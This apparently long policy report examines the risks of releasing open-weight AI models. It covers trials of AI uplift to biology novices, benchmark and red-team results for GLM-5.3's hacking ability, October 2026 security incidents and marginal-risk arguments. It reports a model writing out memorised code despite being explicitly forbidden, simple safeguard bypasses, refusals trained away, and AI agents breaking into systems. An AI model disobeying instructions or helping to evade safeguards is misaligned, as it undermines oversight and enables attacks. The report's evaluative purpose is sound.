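*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

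Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and so did five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across four tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was from 26% less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

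AI's help was much clearer for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no science background and alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and most did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

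Planning an attack falls somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. One group planned with an unreleased model, another planned with ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

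The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found a material improvement in the radiological plans but not in the biology plans. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Under this strict standard, a smaller benefit in biology could have gone undetected.

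Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested. A developer of open models couldn't rely on that result, because users can undo both measures.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller planning trial for Beam. It gave ten people without a science background access to Beam and another ten access to Kimi K3, and asked both groups to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

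The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because every participant had AI and nobody knows how a group without it would have done. Refusals may also have held the Beam group back, and that effect would shrink once someone had removed them. The one participant who scored 56 may matter more than the 17 who scored zero when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

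Some company trials have found more benefit. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 4 gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's tests, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 greatly helped novices answer hard biology questions but gave them at most modest help in the laboratory. The evidence on planning is mixed. The trials mostly studied people with very little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell-growing task, but few of their participants had much experience.

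### Why test scores don't translate into laboratory success

All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's on questions in their own field. Yet most novices who had two of these models to help them couldn't produce a plan that earned any points.

One reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask, which follow-up question would help, or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

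Laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But experts can misjudge which skills are hard to learn alone. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

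People also didn't use the models to their full potential. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Using AI more didn't make someone more likely to succeed at growing cells, so access alone was not enough. In the computer-based trial, the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

The last finding helps explain why a high test score can overstate what a novice will achieve, but it also suggests that novices would do better if the model handled more of the work itself. AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on some computer-based tasks, including laboratory automation, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. An agent that picks the right questions and checks its own answers would remove part of the novice's disadvantage, although somebody would still have to do the physical work or have access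 to an automated laboratory.

For a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, a high score on biology questions is therefore a warning to investigate further. The best follow-up is a laboratory trial, which is expensive and takes far longer than the eleven days Moonshot allowed for Kimi K3.

### What a worst-case test can miss

A worst-case test is only as good as the attack the developer carries out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small and lacked, for example, real software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They gave the model only basic tools, though other researchers have found that software that divides a task among several agents can improve results. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

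The developer also has an incentive to stop early, since a half-hearted attack makes the model look safer. OpenAI had some of the best training methods, but a smaller company might try just as hard and still miss what a better-equipped attacker would find. A worst-case result means little unless the developer also reports how much computing power it used, what data and tools the model had, and whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

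Even a thorough test can't include methods that don't exist yet. After release, people can connect the weights to better software, train them on new data or combine them with newer models. The altered gpt-oss often failed at cybersecurity because it used its time poorly and stopped too soon, and better software might help with both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools designed for biology make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and protocols.

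The models used for comparison go out of date too. When gpt-oss was published, SecureBio's outside tests of it didn't include two of the three open models that OpenAI used for comparison. Those two, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after the analysis was complete.

Results from trials with human participants go out of date just as quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its participants used the best closed models of that summer. If open models trail closed ones by about four months on broad tests, the best open models of December 2026 are well ahead of the models those participants used. No trial of similar size has yet tested whether novices do better with these newer models.

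New evidence may also come too late, since the developer can't change copies that people already have. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers of open models set more conservative thresholds for concerning test results than they would for a closed model.

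## GLM-5.3 and the evidence on cyberattacks

In OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study, the altered gpt-oss failed every time it had to work through a simulated computer network without hints. A year later, an open-weight model sometimes succeeded at this kind of task. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding back the weights for two weeks because, the company warned, the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

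People had argued for years about whether such a release would do serious damage. After GLM-5.3 came out, they could compare their predictions with events, but the events were hard to interpret.

### How a flaw becomes an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an outsider can use to make a program misbehave. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with updates called patches, and a vulnerability they don't yet know about is called a zero-day. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the attacker wants, such as running the attacker's own program. Many vulnerabilities only make software crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine can take a lot of expert work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate step, in which the attacker turns vulnerabilities into "exploit primitives", which are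 limited abilities such as reading a protected part of memory, and then combines them into a complete attack.

A working exploit usually gives access to one program or one machine. In a multi-stage attack, the intruder moves from there to other machines until they reach something worth stealing or damaging. Each stage depends on the ones before it, and the intruder has to notice when something has failed and find another way. A model can be good at spotting flaws and still poor at exploiting them, so a single score for "hacking" is not very informative.

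### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It then compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of a Claude model without cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic supplies only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported the results for Reuters. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can identify security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write an exploit for a given vulnerability, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In Z.ai's timed test of attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks within two hours and 130 within six, compared with 181 and 247 for Mythos 5.

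The CyberGym test uses vulnerabilities that people have already found, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) warns that the CyberGym score does not measure how well a model discovers new ones.

### What outside testers found

Japan's AI Safety Institute also used ExploitBench, and its experience shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The benchmark has 41 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits code, and a scoring tool runs it and gives a score from 0 to 16 based on what it achieves. A model gets 16 if it achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker could make the program run any code they liked.

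In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not score on them. The institute then changed three settings in its testing software that controlled how the model used its reasoning and whether it saw its earlier reasoning. The table shows the results after this change, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The highest level covers arbitrary code execution and control over which instruction the program runs next.

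| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

A tester who saw only the first run would have judged GLM-5.3 nearly harmless. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings caused the difference in results. It warns that a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because people who download the weights can change the tools and instructions. Four weeks earlier, the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

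The test was also cheap. Testing GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per task, and took 74 hours of running time.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI gave the model an ExploitBench score of about 9.8, counting the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one try. Z.ai's score of 54.4% equals 8.70 points on the same scale. The three results are close, and the extra tries probably explain much of CAISI's higher figure.

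Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's restricted hacking models. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Mythos Preview came out in April, about four months before GLM-5.3.

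This near tie is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Z.ai reported between its model and Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The discrepancy may arise partly because ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, whereas Anthropic's figures count exploits. Anthropic, which had warned that such abilities would spread, put GLM-5.3 closer to its own models than Z.ai did.

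Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These bypasses matter most when people use GLM-5.3 through a host, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether the published version of GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks in thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, each set in a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had never recorded a stronger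 result for an open model.

GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten scenarios, and completing three "at least once" doesn't show how reliably it could repeat them. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months for multi-stage attacks, twice the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for earlier open models.

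### How much to trust the results

Almost everyone who tested GLM-5.3 had an interest in the outcome. Z.ai advertises its model with high scores. Anthropic sells a competing product, and *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that substantial commercial interests are at stake in the dispute over open models. Supporters of openness have such interests too, including Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that open models run on. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and Irregular's business depends on concern about AI security. The Japanese institute has no model to sell, and its ExploitBench score nearly matches Z.ai's, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain the result.

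A more serious problem is that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the flaw is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than estimates of how well any of them would do on unfamiliar software.

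ExploitBench has a similar weakness because its vulnerabilities are public, and a model may have read the published analyses and patches. The test also runs V8 alone, while a real browser adds defences such as a sandbox, which isolates a compromised part of the program from the rest of the computer. An exploit that scores 16 points may therefore not work against a real browser.

An experiment by Epoch AI partly answers this objection. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, even if they clicked on nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this result and points out that an attacker would still have to put such a site online and get people to visit it. Even so, the experiment shows that skilled people can use GLM-5.3 to attack a real browser.

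### The same skill used for defence

Someone who can find a vulnerability can report it and get it fixed. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were rated medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the flaws as verified and names Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin among Z.ai's partners in the work. Anthropic reports that the defenders who had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

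Totals like these show how much a model can find, but not how much safer anyone is, and they can mislead if nobody checks them carefully. In the CyberGym study, for example, 759 crashes yielded 9 confirmed zero-days after people checked them by hand. A volunteer who maintains a small project may not have time to check a long list of AI-generated reports, let alone write the patches.

Open weights give defenders some advantages. A company can scan its private code without sending it to anyone. A model that rarely refuses is useful to a security team, since much of the team's legitimate work looks like hacking. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities.

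The Japanese institute suggests a different use for its test results. Security teams can't fix every vulnerability at once, so they rank them by severity and by whether attackers are already using them. The institute proposes that teams also consider whether an open model has managed to exploit each vulnerability. It hasn't yet tested whether this would improve their decisions.

### Predictions of disaster, and Black October

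When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people expected terrible consequences if criminals got hold of a similar model. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said this "would be an actual disaster", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos". Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI recorded that these sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

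Nathan Lambert was one of the sceptics, although he had conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model at the level of Mythos was a harder case than earlier alarms about open weights. On October 6 he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people had feared, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He wrote that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, security incidents would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He also said that people who predicted unprecedented harm from current open models had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

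The argument has two weak points. First, a month is a short time, because attackers need to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. Second, conditions had changed between April and August, when GLM-5.3 was released. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months by then, and GLM-5.3 users could not exploit any flaws that defenders had already fixed. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done, and may even be a sign that the defenders' head start worked.

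In October, security researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. An attacker could use them to take control of the server of any website running an unpatched version, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The PHP developers had planned to distribute the patch before announcing the flaws, but the fix came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, whose team released it, said one of the original researchers had told them a few days earlier that something was coming in PHP, and that they found the same flaw independently that night. If a hint lets a capable team rediscover a vulnerability within hours, defenders have very little time to prepare a patch quietly.

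Davis (2026) reported in *BTH News* that attackers were using the PHP flaws by October 29. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions, and the *Wall Street Journal* described emergency security teams as strained. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage so far, because most of the important hacks were by people testing security or looking for flaws to report. One group of testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz considered the lack of major damage lucky and did not expect it to last.

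On October 30, Lambert still largely stood by what he had written, but he was now nervous about it and stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert. "Fine" no longer seemed to him the right word, because he now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He thought the trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and he took the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. He gave the Binance case little weight because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked.

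The dispute is partly about what counts as a disaster. Lambert's critics objected that most people worried about AI had never predicted a disaster, and he agreed that some had spoken reasonably about a new period of instability. The events of October should be reassuring to anyone who expected the internet to fail, but those who expected a steady rise in serious incidents, with a lot of urgent repair work, could say that it had begun.

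### Which models were involved?

The October incidents are weaker evidence about open models than their timing might suggest. The people who found the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. Closed models were also involved in some of the best-documented AI hacking of the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own agents. None of this required published weights. The attackers who later exploited the PHP flaws may have used an open model, a closed model or no model at all.

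Davis also reported that South Korean police arrested people accused of using AI to attack more than 90 organisations. The accusation alone doesn't show whether the model was open or closed. It is unclear whether the Binance theft involved AI at all.

The firmest evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from researchers and includes Epoch AI's Firefox exploit. According to Lambert, no one had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by October 6. The Japanese institute does mention reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. So criminals do use open models, but it is unclear from those reports how much the models helped.

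Evidence is lacking partly because of how investigators learn which model an attacker used. When criminals use a closed model, the developer has records of their requests. Anthropic could describe an espionage campaign carried out largely by AI because the attackers had used Claude. When criminals run an open model on a private machine, no developer or host has records. Investigators have only what the attacker left on the victim's systems, such as log entries and pieces of code, which many models or a human programmer could have produced. They may learn more if the police seize the attacker's computer, or if the attacker uses someone else's, as in the cloud cases.

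GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai released in late August, can be run privately without a data centre, on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn (2026), *we have a year to fix security everywhere*. A copy that refused almost nothing was online by early September. Saxe's main worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is that criminals could use private models like these to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Saxe argues that most criminal groups have no single bottleneck that a model would remove, but that they could benefit from help with many tasks at once.

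Public records of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably overstate the share of closed models, which limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of cases involving GLM-5.3. If hospitals and banks were failing everywhere, people would notice no matter which model was responsible, so a calm period is evidence against the most extreme predictions. A rise in ordinary break-ins is much harder to interpret, because open models could be causing a substantial part of it without leaving any sign investigators could recognise.

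### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that research and policy can shape the balance between attack and defence, and that neither side is bound to win. Lambert thinks that open models help to keep the two sides balanced. His view is plausible for well-staffed companies, which can scan their own code before anyone else sees it and install patches on the day they come out.

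Everyone who patches slowly is worse off. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In August, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, about two days after its disclosure, according to OODA Loop's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. A small clinic may take weeks to install an update, and some older devices never get one. A model that speeds up both attack and defence could help the best-defended organisations while making these slower ones easier targets.

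A June 2026 column in Lawfare concluded that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors was an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. GLM-5.3 came four months after Mythos Preview, which supports the first claim, because Anthropic's restrictions on its own model couldn't stop another company from building something similar. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. The value of this one depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing had patches by August, and how many computers had installed them.

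## Marginal risk: compared with what?

Before publishing gpt-oss and Inkling, OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked how much the release would add to what people could already do. That addition is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the weights are released minus the baseline, which is the expected harm if they are not. A very capable model can have a low marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good.

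*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private, so the baseline is always partly a guess.

### Web search, open models or closed models

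In 2023, Gopal and colleagues reported that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They advised policymakers to prevent the weights of such models from spreading. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that Gopal's team hadn't compared the models' answers with what anyone could find online. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND later made that comparison. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024).

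The models of 2023 seemed to add little beyond what web search already offered. Newer models add more, at least for work done on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet.

The increase in risk looks much smaller if the baseline is other open models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed about equally well on a biology test of practical know-how in August 2025. The best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts, but one more open model of that quality would have added little risk.

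A third baseline is a world in which the most capable models are all closed and well guarded. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this baseline for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but calls the estimate quite uncertain. Most of these deaths come from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the post's count. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires a larger added chance or the possibility of much worse pandemics.

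By the definition, the baseline is what would happen if the developer withheld this model. If an equally capable open model is already online, attackers can download that one, and a comparison with web search exaggerates the harm of the new release. The figure of 100,000 deaths covers the harm from having any such open models at all, so it is little help in estimating the harm added by a second or third.

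Comparing models by ability alone can also make a release look too safe. Most criminals couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's near tie with it at building exploits doesn't show that publishing GLM-5.3 added no risk. The best model they could already download was a more realistic baseline, and GLM-5.3 was well ahead of its open predecessor. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models' safeguards sometimes fail too, so an analyst has to check how well they work before treating a closed release as the safe alternative.

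### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to two kinds of misuse, with very different results. The table shows their assessment as of February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or public figures |
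| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one usable flaw | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scanning, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns |
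| 4. Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way with an open model | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible, but acting against specially tailored versions is |
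| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance with attackers doesn't change dramatically | People will keep misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong. They think much of the disagreement over open models arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

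The cybersecurity column is now out of date. Since the tests of GLM-5.3, step four should include strong evidence from researchers, though still little from real attacks. Step six's assumption of a stable balance between attackers and defenders also looks much less reliable than it did in 2024.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to publish, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Counting the benefits can change the answer. The forum post estimates 100,000 deaths a year but still concludes that the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the harms. It argues that outside researchers could use the weights for safety work and that the public would learn sooner what AI can do, which would reduce the chance of AI systems taking control from people, a chance it puts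 at roughly 30%. Readers who think the chance is far lower have little reason to accept this argument, and even the post doesn't go as far as campaigning for release.

### Abusive images

Sexual images made without consent are the longest-documented misuse of open models. Kapoor and colleagues collected evidence up to early 2024, including several incidents that clearly harmed people. They give no total for the images made with open models, so their evidence doesn't establish the exact size of the problem.

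People made such images long before these models existed, but open models added the ability to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Many of the best-known image models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits on what users make, but users can easily get around those limits on an open model. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police.

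The evidence is stronger here than for biological weapons or cyberattacks, partly because the harm is common and visible. Assessing the risk from biological weapons requires estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe, and detecting a cyberattack can require reconstructing the intrusion from log files.

This history also shows a weakness in using marginal risk to decide whether to release a model. The older image models remain in circulation, so a new one of similar quality adds little to what abusers can already do. Its developer could truthfully call the marginal risk low, and so could the developer of every similar model after it, while the abuse continues.

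### How small steps add up

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2% a year. Ten open models then come out one after another, and each raises the chance by a tenth of its current level. The result is

2% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2%

The first release adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance, and the tenth adds about 0.47. A rule that allowed any release adding less than half a point would have let all ten through, although together they more than doubled the yearly chance, raising it by 3.2 points. The calculation for each release is correct, but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the increases.

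The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning for successive open releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a developer's open model with its previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope".

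*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a developer can pass a marginal risk test by splitting the same progress into smaller, more frequent releases. In the example above, twenty releases that each raised the chance by just under 5% would also bring it to 5.2%. The post adds that the number of developers matters too, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%.

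The example leaves out improvements in defence. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that these could keep the risk down. If defenders cut the chance by a tenth after each release, it would end at about 1.8%, slightly below where it started. But a developer can take credit only for defences that its release made possible. If a hospital would have replaced its old software anyway, that improvement belongs in the baseline.

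### If a rival would publish anyway

A developer can reply that it controls only its own releases. If it withholds a model and a rival publishes an equally capable one a week later, it will have lost its customers to delay attackers by a week. Large companies take this argument seriously. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred in some way to the risk from competitors' models.

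The argument that a rival would publish an equal model anyway is stronger when that release is sooner and more certain. Suppose releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.3 percentage points until someone else published an equal one. If a rival is certain to do so in four months, releasing the model now adds only 0.1 points in total. If there is a 50% chance that the rival publishes in four months, and otherwise nobody does for three years, the expected addition is 0.5 points (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.9), five times as much.

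The evidence that a new open model has close substitutes varies by field. The argument that releasing one adds little risk because similar models are already available was fairly strong for biology in 2025, when several open models had similar scores. They still did in Reflection AI's later comparison. The argument was weaker for GLM-5.3, which led the other open models in cybersecurity.

Similar scores don't guarantee that attackers would switch. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company loosens its safeguards to match a rival's. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. Attackers must know that the rival's model is dangerous and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must be no more useful together than separately. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where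 the other is weak.

The argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available mostly fails for accidents. If two models both give dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use either of them.

A developer can check a rival's model more easily when the weights are public, because it can download the model and run the same tests. The results can still be badly wrong, as the Japanese institute's were in its first run of GLM-5.3. If an error made the rival's model look more dangerous than it is, the developer would underestimate the risk its own release adds.

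The reply also assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on the developer's. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests. A few weeks is too short to train such a model from scratch, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented those models from being built by withholding gpt-oss. Its release may still have influenced the decision to publish them, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

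One release can lead to another in clearer ways. Rivals can learn from the published model's design or start from its weights. A company whose policy refers to competitors' models may relax its own standards. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, their predictions come true, even though they might all have preferred to wait. As evidence on the other side, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and Z.ai published a comparable model anyway.

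*Marginal risk is BS* also objects on moral grounds that if a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the risk is unacceptable even if another laboratory is equally careless. A commenter replied with an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is already 86.4% with two developers, and a third raises it only to 89.3%. The post's author conceded that the original calculation was too simple, but the commenter agreed that such calculations ignore the possibility that developers might agree to stop. An increase of only three percentage points is also little reassurance when the total risk is near 90%.

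### Rules that would stop the drift

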